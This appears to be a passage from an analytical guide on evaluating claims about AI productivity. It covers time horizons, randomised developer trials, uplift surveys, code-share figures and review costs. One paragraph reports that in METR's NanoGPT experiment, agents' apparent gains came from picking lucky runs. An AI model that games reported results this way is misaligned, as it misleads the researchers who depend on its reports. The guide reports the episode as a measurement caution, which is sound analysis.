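The first sum is the improvement on March's mix of work, and the second is the effect of the new mix. In the imaginary example, the agents improved by 20 points and the harder mix lowered their score by 30. A cleaner method would be to save the March tasks and give them to the October agents, provided the agents could not look up the solutions.

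The rates also depend on which outcomes OpenAI counted. The September charts left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If a company records 35 successes, 41 failures and 24 uncertain cases, leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 46%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 59%.

### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared the time horizons that benchmarks imply with those that OpenAI and Google have reported for their own work. He inferred the benchmark horizons from the ECI, using its relation to METR's results. At 80% success, the inferred horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

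Those ratios compare each company's internal horizon with a benchmark estimate for the same model. Naam also compared the internal horizons with the 26.7 hours he inferred for the leading models as of 1 September, which gave ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. If the smaller, same-model ratios use the same internal horizons, the benchmark horizons for those models are a little over six hours.

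OpenAI's published success rates roughly support the 12-minute figure. If we place the two October rates at the geometric midpoints of their bands (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw METR's curve through them, we get a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. This is only a rough check, because 16 minutes is far below both bands.

In an addendum, Naam addresses three objections from critics. The first is that the ECI may be the wrong measure. Most of its benchmarks have no human timings, and converting scores into hours adds error. METR's new results can help check this. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be about 4 hours with the slope of 0.6 used earlier for illustration, or 10 hours with a slope of 1. Naam's six hours is within that range, but his 26.7 hours is above it. The ratios of 33 and 41 therefore look more reliable than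 those of 133 and 177. Naam also compares the internal figures with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, and gets ratios of 111 and 114. This comparison does not depend on the ECI, but it tests a forecast rather than a benchmark.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam responds that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, and he criticises it for redacting the most compelling evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's own headline figure, which is that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. This figure does not settle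 the matter because it cannot be converted into an 80% horizon. The objection also applies mainly to the comparison with the leading models, because the smaller ratios compare each company with its own model.

The objection about impossible tasks is potentially the most damaging. METR designs its tasks so that people can complete them, whereas a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that is not in the code, or to make an idea work that is simply wrong. Let q be the share of delegated tasks that nobody could complete. METR's curve then becomes:

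p = (1 − q) / (1 + (t/h)^b)

and the 80% horizon is h((1 − q)/0.8 − 1)^(1/b). With b at 0.6, a q of 10% makes the 80% horizon about three times shorter. A q of 17.5% makes it 32 times shorter, which would account for almost the whole of the gap at OpenAI. Once q reaches 20%, no task is short enough for 80% success. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive, as it falls only by about half when q is 17.5%.

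If impossible tasks are the main cause, the gap should therefore be much smaller when the comparison is made at 50%. The 50% horizon for OpenAI was roughly 2.2 hours, and METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra is about a working week. The ratio is about 18, which is smaller than 33 but still large. Both figures are approximate and may not refer to the same mix of models, but impossible tasks do not seem to be the whole explanation.

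The two horizons also measure human time differently. METR's times mostly come from contractors who had never seen the project. OpenAI's are estimates of human effort, probably made with a researcher who knows the code in mind. Witkin cites a small comparison in which METR's own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors on problems from METR's code. If the same difference applied here, the ratio of 33 would shrink to between about 2 and 7. The adjustment is probably smaller for long tasks, because a contractor who spends a week on a project has time to learn it. ErnestScribbler also found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

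The ratio may also exaggerate the gap. Nguyen and Fithian found that, among METR's tasks, those that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than those that take 2 minutes. A model that moves from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 has therefore improved much less than one that moves from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Naam's internal horizons of 9 and 12 minutes fall within this 2-to-30-minute range. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, a small increase in difficulty could make the horizon several times shorter.

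So the two quantities are not directly comparable, and the 33 doesn't measure how wrong METR's chart is. Naam is still right that anyone who reads a benchmark horizon as the length of task a company can safely hand over will be badly misled. Newsroom America notes that OpenAI itself reported weaker performance on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

How much this matters for a forecast depends on growth. If real work lags the benchmark by a fixed factor k, and both double every T months, real work reaches any given horizon later by:

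delay = T × log₂ k

For k = 33 and T = 3.6, the delay is 18 months. That would matter to the memo's readers but would hardly overturn a forecast of rapid progress. A difference in growth rates would overturn it, because the gap would keep widening. Naam argues that the rates do differ, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark forecasts predicted.

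The published success rates partly fit his argument. Fitting the same curve to the March rates gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes, which implies that the horizon doubled every five months up to October. That is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. A constant share of impossible tasks cannot explain this, because it would shorten the horizon by the same factor in both months. Either reliability is improving more slowly than the ability to succeed half the time, or the change in delegated work has distorted the curve. Two success rates per month are too few to tell which.

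### Grading models on an employer's own work

An employer can avoid the problem of shifting tasks by giving several models the same tasks from its own work and judging the results by the standard it sets for employees. Hong ran such a test at Epoch AI, and none of the six models met the standard. One research group's result may not apply to a software department, but the department can run the same kind of test on its own work.

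The grading rule can greatly affect the score in such a test. Suppose a model completes four-fifths of what an employer asked for on every task, but the employer would accept only complete work from an employee. The model would score 80% under a rule that gives partial credit and zero under one that counts only acceptable work. Forecasters could reach very different conclusions about how soon models will replace staff, depending on which score they see.

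### Matching the test to the work

To check this, a forecaster can list the features of the work being forecast, mark the ones the test contained, and look for another result that covers the rest. Writing the list before looking at the trial works best, because otherwise the trial's tasks tend to shape the forecaster's idea of what the job involves. Calendars, review comments and records of past failures are better sources for the list than a job description.

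The table applies this to the memo.

| Feature of the engineers' work | Did the ticket trial contain it? | A result that has it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what is worth doing | No, each ticket already stated a problem | Evaluation design at METR |
| Knowledge of existing code and past decisions | Probably, if the tickets came from the department | Delegated tasks at OpenAI |
| Acceptance by people who know the work | Unclear, as the memo does not define "closed" | METR's follow-up work that scored the whole result |
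| Agreement with colleagues and customers | No sign of it | None of those discussed here |
| Errors that appear weeks later | No, the trial lasted two days | None of those discussed here |
| Work that nobody would choose to give to an agent | Unlikely | None of those discussed here |

If there is a result from tasks closer to the work being forecast, the forecaster should use it to estimate the level of performance. The benchmark should then be used only for the rate of growth, after checking whether the closer result has grown at a similar rate. For the memo, OpenAI's success rates suggest that agents with impressive benchmark scores may finish only about half of the tasks that take a person a few hours, but these rates don't measure performance on tasks that researchers kept for themselves.

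The last three rows require a new test. The department could draw 30 items at random from last month's record of everything its engineers did, including the ones that look unsuitable, and give them to the agents. Colleagues would then review the results without knowing who produced them, and check again for errors a month later. If the agents succeeded on 15 of the 30, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 33% to 67%. That range is wide, but unlike a result from the 120 closed tickets, it would describe the department's work.

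## Checking the baseline

Suppose the department runs that test and the agents succeed on 15 of the 30 items. Interpreting that result requires three baselines. The first is how many of the same items engineers would finish, which might be 28 or only 20. The second is the department's speed on this work before it had agents, which may have been just as high. The third is the number of successes someone following the trend would have predicted without the test, which might also be 15. Forecasts from a single experiment often lack all three.

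The baseline for converting AI output into a number of workers is how much people produce on the same tasks, with the same tools and time. The memo's rate of 2 tickets a day probably comes from ordinary weeks that include meetings. If engineers who worked only on the trial's tickets closed 5 a day, the agents would equal 12 engineers instead of 30. They would then need 5.3 doublings to match 480 engineers, which would take 32 months instead of 24. Forecasts that leave out this baseline therefore tend to overstate how many workers the AI equals.

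Measuring how much AI adds requires a comparison with the same work done without it. Suppose a department closes 1,000 tickets in the month before it adopts agents and 1,300 in the month after. New staff, easier tickets or an approaching deadline may account for some of the extra 300. Without a comparison group that works without agents during the same month, the forecaster would credit AI with all 300.

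A simple baseline forecast, such as "no change" or "the trend continues", shows what anyone could have predicted without the experiment. A reader who doesn't make this comparison may mistake a restatement of the existing trend for a discovery, or trust a method that has been less accurate than a forecast of no change.

### Developers with and without AI

METR built a no-AI baseline into a randomised trial in early 2025, using AI tools that are now long out of date. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, and for almost all of them a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Because they described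 each task before the coin flip, they couldn't appear more productive by using AI to split one job into several.

The researchers measured the percentage change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers adjusted for that.

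The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they were wrong about the direction of AI's effect, even after weeks of experiencing it, which is a reason to be cautious about any forecast that relies on what staff say AI has done for them.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown, including the developers' optimism about AI, their familiarity with the code and the size of the projects. The AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The researchers warned against generalising, because they thought AI might bring large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and better models might speed up even these developers.

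### Why the follow-up could not settle the question

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

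People have read too much into these trials in both directions. Some writers were still presenting the 19% slowdown as METR's current finding in April 2026. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the original group's estimate as "essentially unchanged" in the follow-up, although it had moved from a 19% slowdown to an 18% time saving. The similar size of the two numbers may have hidden the change of sign. In the other direction, *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) describes posts that announced an 18% productivity boost, but both of the follow-up's intervals include zero, and METR called its data only very weak evidence for the size of any increase in speed.

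The design failed because it required people to give up AI on half their tasks. More developers than before declined to take part, probably in part because METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks for which the coin flip had ruled out AI.

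Holding back tasks from a trial can shrink the measured effect considerably. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each by hand. AI cuts four of them to half an hour and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 30% of the total time. If the developer holds back three of those four, the measured saving falls to 11%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. Timing the work had also become harder, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR takes the new data as a sign that recent models speed developers up materially, but says this kind of trial is no longer reliable.

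METR then began changing the design, but each option it listed has a drawback. Shorter, better-paid experiments should make people more willing to follow the rules. Assigning each developer to AI or no AI for the whole study would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but it would put off more people and make an effect harder to detect. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to work on, but the work would no longer be their own.

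METR's November pilot used a fixed task and dropped the no-AI condition, so its 1.8-fold speed-up is relative to working with Opus 4.6. To estimate the gain over unaided work, one would have to multiply 1.8 by the effect of Opus 4.6 on speed for the same task. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast, the total speed-up would be 2.7-fold. If it slowed them as much as the early-2025 tools slowed the developers in the original study, the total would be 1.5-fold.

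### Recent estimates of uplift

Because trials have run into difficulties, forecasters have turned to surveys and indirect estimates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) collected several in August. The highest was 4, the average from a survey of Anthropic's staff. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole, and Kokotajlo's median for coding was 2.

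In July, Kwa (2026) inferred an uplift of about 2.5 for Anthropic's researchers from how much code they were producing, though others at METR disagree with the analysis. METR's November assessment looked at the overall pace of Anthropic's AI progress and found a possible acceleration by a factor of two, according to Newsroom America. METR says researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret the evidence, much of which Anthropic redacted.

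The table converts the trial results into speeds, using 1/(1 + S), so that a figure below 1 is a slowdown.

| Estimate | Speed relative to baseline | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | 0.84 | Similar tasks without AI |
| METR follow-up, returning developers | 1.22 | Similar tasks without AI |
| METR follow-up, new developers | 1.04 | Similar tasks without AI |
| Anthropic staff survey, spring 2026 | 4 | Staff's own idea of their output without AI |
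| Kwa, July 2026 | About 2.5 | Researchers' output before coding agents, inferred from code |
| METR assessment, November 2026 | About 2 | Anthropic's rate of progress without AI |
| METR pilot, November 2026 | 1.8 | The same job with Opus 4.6 |

The staff survey is the weakest of these. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a survey of staff, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about overall risk. It cited the sample size, the framing of the survey and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. The developers in the 2025 trial believed that AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, when by measurement it had made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by about half. Correcting for the same overestimate would reduce Anthropic's figure of 4 to about 2.7. Nobody has measured how far off Anthropic's staff are, and they have far more experience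 with AI than those developers had.

Kwa's 2.5 refers to the uplift in researchers' speed, while METR's factor of two refers to the acceleration of AI progress. Doubling researchers' speed does not double the pace of progress, because AI research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from Greenblatt in which, for a fixed amount of computing power, progress accelerates by the researchers' uplift raised to the power 0.55. By that formula, an uplift of 2.5 accelerates progress by a factor of about 1.7, and doubling the pace of progress requires an uplift of about 3.5. A forecaster who confuses the two quantities will make a large error.

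Time horizons alone aren't enough to estimate uplift either. METR (2026) explains in a January note that estimating uplift requires knowing how long people take on a task of a given length with help from an AI of a given horizon, which requires much richer data, such as screen recordings.

### How long the tasks take people

METR's time horizons depend on the human baseline because they are defined by how long tasks take people. That baseline is weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most for current models. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 update, used 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and relied on estimates for the other 26.

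Such estimates can be badly off. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task that the contributor designed with an easy and a hard version. METR's data listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard one at 10. Measured times have a different problem, because they exist only when somebody finishes the task. The post suggests that a task taking anywhere from 1 to 100 hours would get about the same measured time as one taking 1 to 10, if both had been timed successfully.

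Revising the task set can therefore change a model's horizon even when the model stays the same. In the January update, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 2.3 hours to 3.6. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on 29 November 2026, tested how much uncertainty in the human times matters. METR averages the times from successful attempts only. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 4 hours, and a third gives up after 8. The geometric mean of the two successes is 2.8 hours. The third person would have needed more than 8 hours, so the mean for all three is at least 4 hours, or 41% higher. Across METR's data, taking failed attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. METR's method appears to understate what the models can do, at least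 by this measure.

If the timings are off by as much as people usually differ from one another, every horizon changes by the same factor of 2.3. That factor cancels out of the ratio between two horizons, so doubling times moved by less than 10%, and a forecast date changes only because its starting level does. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

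If METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, the resulting bias would not cancel out. METR's times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

### When people fail as well

People also fail at tasks, and more often at long ones, so a 50% success rate may be better than it sounds. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing a model directly with METR's human testers. It measures the longest task on which the model is still more reliable than the testers, which is where their success curves cross. On this measure the doubling time is 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

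The slopes of the curves can explain the difference. If b is the slope of the model's curve, B is the slope of the human curve, and both stay fixed, then:

doubling time of the crossing point = doubling time of the 50% horizon × (1 − B/b)

A doubling time of 1.9 months corresponds to a B/b ratio of 0.72. A ratio of 0.5 would give 3.4 months and a ratio of 0.85 only one month, so modest errors in the human slope change the doubling time a lot. The slope is also hard to interpret, because a contractor who gives up on a long test may well have finished the same task in a job, where somebody was waiting for the result. If such failures make people look less reliable on long tasks than they are, the human curve falls too steeply. The crossing point then moves to a longer task and appears to grow too fast.

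For very long tasks, it is also unclear whether the baseline should be one person or a team. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide, whereas several people can work on parts of a month-long software project in parallel. A colleague of Cotra's at METR has proposed using the calendar time that a large team would need. A project that takes one engineer 160 hours might take four engineers 50 hours, so the horizon of an AI system that completes it could be either length, depending on the baseline.

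Comparing finished work requires no timing. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* measures the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as a human professional's. Fable 5 reached 15.8%, compared with 2.5% for the best agent at the benchmark's release. Unlike the memo's comparison, this one uses the same projects for the AI and the human. The percentage still doesn't translate into a number of workers, because someone has to find out which projects the AI got right and do the rest.

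### Testing a forecast against a simpler one

The expert predictions for METR's 2025 trial show how hard it can be to beat a simple forecast. Economists predicted a 39% time saving, but the result was a 19% slowdown, so they missed by 58 percentage points. A forecast that AI would make no difference would have missed by 19 points.

For a quantity that has been growing for years, "no change" is usually too easy an opponent, and a forecast should also have to beat "the trend continues". The forecaster writes down all three predictions in advance and later compares their errors. Counting errors in doublings treats a forecast of half the outcome as being as wrong as a forecast of twice the outcome:

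error = |log₂(forecast / outcome)|

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the simple forecast)

A positive skill means that the forecast beat the simple one, and a perfect forecast scores 1.

Cotra's predictions make a good test case. In January 2026, the longest 50% horizon METR had measured was about 5 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra guessed 24. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and in March Cotra raised the guess to over 100. The table assumes an outcome of 40 hours, based on the figure of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra. The score is provisional because the year is not quite over and METR has changed its tasks.

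| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Hours | Error in doublings | Skill against the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| The trend continues | 20 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Cotra, January | 24 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Cotra, March | 100 | 1.3 | −0.3 |

On these numbers, the January guess was slightly more accurate than the trend, and the March revision, which followed one striking result, was too high. It is uncertain whether the revision was less accurate than the trend, because the two would tie at an outcome of about 45 hours, and METR cannot measure horizons precisely enough to tell 40 from 45. The score firmly establishes only that "no change" was a poor forecast.

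A forecast that "the trend continues" also needs a start date. METR's January update gives a doubling time of 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Starting from 5 hours, a year of growth at those rates gives about 18, 34 or 86 hours. The choice of curve also matters. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* presents four models that fit METR's past data equally well but give very different forecasts. A forecaster who chooses the trend after seeing the outcome can make almost any prediction look good.

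The memo's forecast extends a trend drawn through two trials, so those trials cannot test it, but an older one could. Suppose that agents had closed 45 tickets in a trial twelve months ago. The memo's method would have extended the rise from 45 to 60 tickets and predicted 80 for the latest trial. The agents closed 120, so the method would have missed by 0.6 doublings, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 1 doubling. That result would mildly support using the method to forecast six months ahead, but would give almost no support for using it to forecast 24 months ahead.

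### Questions for a claim that AI equals some number of workers

- Who were the workers, and did anyone time them on the same tasks? Contractors who are new to a project can take several times as long as the people who maintain it.
- Which tools did they have? Engineers who close 2 tickets a day in 2026 are probably using AI already, so the memo may be comparing agents with engineers who have AI help.
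- How long did each side work? If the memo's agents ran around the clock and the engineers work eight hours, the agents equal 30 engineers per day but only 10 per hour worked.
- What happened to the failures? Leaving out people's failed attempts makes them look faster, and leaving out the agents' failures does the same for the agents.
- Which tasks or people dropped out before the measurement began, and would they have shown a larger or smaller effect?
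- Did people choose, check or repair the agents' work, and did the forecaster subtract their hours?
- Could the agents also do one large job that would occupy that many workers together? Closing 60 separate tickets a day is no evidence that they could.
- How much would the department have produced over the same period without the agents?
- What would "no change" and a trend chosen in advance have predicted, and has the forecaster's method beaten either of them before?

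## Checking what the throughput figure counts

A comparison with a fair baseline can still mislead if its two sides count different things. The memo's agents closed 60 tickets a day, and its engineer closes 2. If a colleague approved the engineer's fixes but nobody approved the agents', these figures don't show that the agents equal 30 engineers, even though both are accurate.

### What the common units measure

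Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, so a token count measures how much a model has run. OpenAI reports that median use, measured in tokens written, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025 in its research department and 13 times higher in its legal department. The second figure doesn't mean that the lawyers did 13 times as much legal work. An agent that takes a longer route to the same answer uses more tokens, so inefficiency can raise the count. Some reports convert tokens into dollars at list prices, but then switching to a more expensive model also raises the figure.

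Lines of code measure the length of a change, not its difficulty or whether anyone needed it. Renaming something across 500 lines can take minutes, while a 60-line fix to subtle logic can take a day. Length was always a rough guide to effort, and it is a worse one now that a model can write long code with almost no human work.

A merged change is one that a project has added to its shared code, usually after somebody approved it. Merged changes are therefore a better unit than lines of code, but they can range from correcting a spelling mistake to replacing a payment system. Tickets vary in the same way, and a department that splits its work into smaller tickets will close more of them.

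Agent-hours measure how long agents run, including time spent on failed attempts. Experiment counts have a similar weakness, since an uninformative run counts as much as one that changes a design. In July, METR (2026) let agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. The running best scores of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, improved steadily. When METR retested the agents' final versions, the improvement disappeared, because the agents had only been picking lucky runs.

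Task speed is how much faster one kind of task gets done. It leaves out how much of the job consists of that task.

OpenAI's two posts on research acceleration use most of these units. In September, OpenAI reported that its median researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day at list prices, and that agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour. By October, according to The Rundown AI, the median was $2,400 and the runtime was 5.7 workdays per researcher. In the September post, OpenAI also reported faster code contributions and a record number of experiments per active experimenter in August, but noted that its computing power had also grown. The November post lists agent use under "inputs", and code changed, experiments and a capability index for OpenAI's own models under "outputs".

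In its September post, OpenAI cautions that overall progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics", because the work that is hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and because computing power also limits progress. A forecaster who quotes the counts should quote this caution with them.

Counts of code or experiments can also miss real gains, such as time saved on technical support. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests for technical support in one of its main internal help channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours because agents answer the questions.

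### What "90% of code" was a share of

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, he said in an interview that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but added that it held "on many teams", not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputes the claim, drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. It estimates that AI wrote about half of the lines the company merged at the time. If the count includes all code that was at all useful, such as single-use scripts, the share was probably closer to 90%.

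Both figures can describe the same company. Suppose staff merge 100,000 lines, half of them written by AI, and AI writes another 400,000 lines of throwaway scripts. AI has then written 50% of the merged code and 90% of all code. The dispute is mostly about which code to include in the total, which Amodei did not specify.

Even when AI's share of the code is well defined, it doesn't show how much faster a team works. Suppose a team used to write 1,000 lines a week. AI's share is 90% if it now writes 900 of those lines, but also if people still write 1,000 and AI adds 9,000. The amount of code is unchanged in the first case and ten times larger in the second. Redwood Research guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because much of the added code has little value. One reader expected at least a fourfold gain, objecting that developers remain responsible for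 the quality of what they merge.

These figures describe 2025, and AI's share has surely risen since. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides a better measure, an index that weights each task by human working time, so a thousand throwaway scripts add little to it. The 26% figure for work that Claude led in August comes from this index.

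### Machine time and human time

Agents at OpenAI ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher, or about 46 hours a day. To convert that into hours of human work, we also need to know what share of the running time led to work somebody used, and how fast the agents did that work compared with a person. If agents are four times as fast as a person and 5% of their running time is useful, they replace about 9 hours of human work. If half of it is useful, they replace about 91 hours.

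Time spent waiting makes it harder to convert an agent's hours into researcher hours. An agent that watches a training run for eight hours may log a full workday, although a researcher would have spent perhaps fifteen minutes in total checking on the run.

In OpenAI's November survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of the people on their team to have the most advanced agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI. If that trade would leave the team equally productive, six people with agents are worth ten without them, and agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Adding 5.7 agent-workdays to each researcher's own day would suggest a factor of 6.7. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence, especially since the developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged even the direction of AI's effect, but the gap between 1.7 and 6.7 is large.

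### Passing the tests and passing review

Many coding benchmarks count a change as correct if it passes automated tests. In March 2026, METR checked how often the people who maintain the software would accept such changes, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of the changes had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

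Reviewers sometimes disagree about good code, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 68%, so that a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers rejected some changes over style or a project's coding standards, and others because they broke other code or did not fix the problem.

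Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after review, so METR does not treat the finding as a limit on what agents can do. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes, and they worked without the automatic checks they normally use. However, METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI changes. The tasks were also small. The human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier study by METR (2025), whose 18 tasks took maintainers 1.3 hours on average.

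The newest model in the review was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, so the 50% rejection rate is too dated to apply to current agents. But the gap had not closed by mid-2026. In the NanoGPT experiment, METR judged that only about 70% of the best models' contributions met the standard for merging.

Suppose that half of the tickets in the memo's trial would fail review. The agents then closed 30 acceptable tickets a day and equal 15 engineers. What happens to the growth rate depends on the earlier model:

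| Acceptance rate, earlier model | Acceptance rate, newer model | Acceptable tickets | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 30, then 60 | 6 months |
| 70% | 50% | 42, then 60 | Almost 12 months |
| 40% | 50% | 24, then 60 | About 4.5 months |

A constant rejection rate changes the level of throughput but not its doubling time, while a rate that shifts over time changes both. METR found that acceptance by maintainers was improving 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points and the difference was much smaller among the leading models alone. This evidence is too weak to use as a correction.

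### Review and repair

Finding out which tickets are acceptable takes time. The memo's engineer closes 2 tickets in an eight-hour day, so each ticket represents about four hours of human work. If reviewers accept 30 of the agents' 60 daily tickets, the agents do the equivalent of 120 hours of human work. If each of the 60 reviews takes half an hour, the department spends 30 hours on review. The net gain is 90 hours a day, or the work of about 11 engineers.

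Engineers might repair the rejected tickets instead of discarding them. At two hours per repair, they would spend another 60 hours and gain another 120, bringing the total net gain to 150 hours, or about 19 engineers. Repair is worthwhile whenever it takes less time than starting again.

For small tasks, review can cancel the gain. If a ticket would take a person 20 minutes, each review takes 10 minutes, and reviewers accept half of the agents' attempts, the department saves no time, however many tickets the agents close.

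Checking can also reduce the gross count itself. On 6 October OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others.

### The rate in a trial and the rate over months

Short trials often produce striking rates. OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI researcher's autonomous agents ran 700 experiments in 2 days* describes a project by Andrej Karpathy. At 350 experiments a day, the agents would run almost 128,000 in a year. They probably could if someone paid for the computing, but there is no reason to expect the last thousand to be as useful as the first.

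METR's NanoGPT experiment is better evidence on this point because it tracked progress as spending grew. METR interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, to make training 1% faster. It then spent more than $10,000 running six agents. The agents achieved more than people would have for the same money only up to a certain budget, which was between zero and $3,000 depending on the model.

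METR thinks agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once they have found those, running them for longer adds little, so a company cannot double the gain by running the same agent twice. The set-up was inefficient, with experiments making up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but METR doubts that a cheaper one would have raised the maximum improvement. Newer models may well keep finding improvements for longer.

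A department can also run out of suitable work. Suppose it has a backlog of 600 tickets that agents can handle, and 20 more arrive each working day. Agents that close 60 a day clear the backlog in 15 days. After that, they can close only the 20 that arrive each day, so they do the work of 10 engineers instead of 30. A two-day trial would be too short to show this drop.

### From a faster task to a faster job

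A claim such as "AI makes coding ten times faster" is about task speed. To find its effect on a whole job, take the time the job used to need as 1, and let s be the share of that time spent on coding. If AI makes coding k times as fast, the coding now takes s/k. The rest still takes 1 − s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

This is Amdahl's law, an argument the computer architect Gene Amdahl made in the 1960s about the limits of adding processors to a computer. If coding takes 40% of the time and becomes ten times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56. Making coding a hundred times as fast raises this only to 1.66, and making it instant raises it to 1.67.

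The share of time spent coding must come from before people had AI. In this example, coding takes only about 6% of the time afterwards, and a forecaster who put that figure into the formula would get a speed-up of 1.06.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. When one kind of work becomes much faster, they tend to do more of it. A developer who can build a data display in ten minutes will build several that nobody would have asked for before. People change the mix only if they expect to benefit, so the law then understates the gain, whereas a count of the faster work overstates it. The gap between the two estimates depends on how well extra coding can substitute for other work. The table shows this for the same 40% share and tenfold speed-up.

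| Assumption | Growth in code | Growth in the value of all work |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and other work are useful only in fixed proportions | 1.56 times | 1.56 times |
| Extra coding can partly replace other work | 10 times | 2.5 times |
| Coding can fully replace other work | 25 times | 10 times |

The middle row uses a standard formula from economics, in which value equals C^0.4 × O^0.6. C is the amount of coding and O the amount of other work, each relative to its old level. Under this formula, people get the most value by still spending 40% of their time on coding. They produce ten times as much code and the same amount of everything else, so value rises by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5. A forecaster who counted only the code would overstate the gain by a factor of about four.

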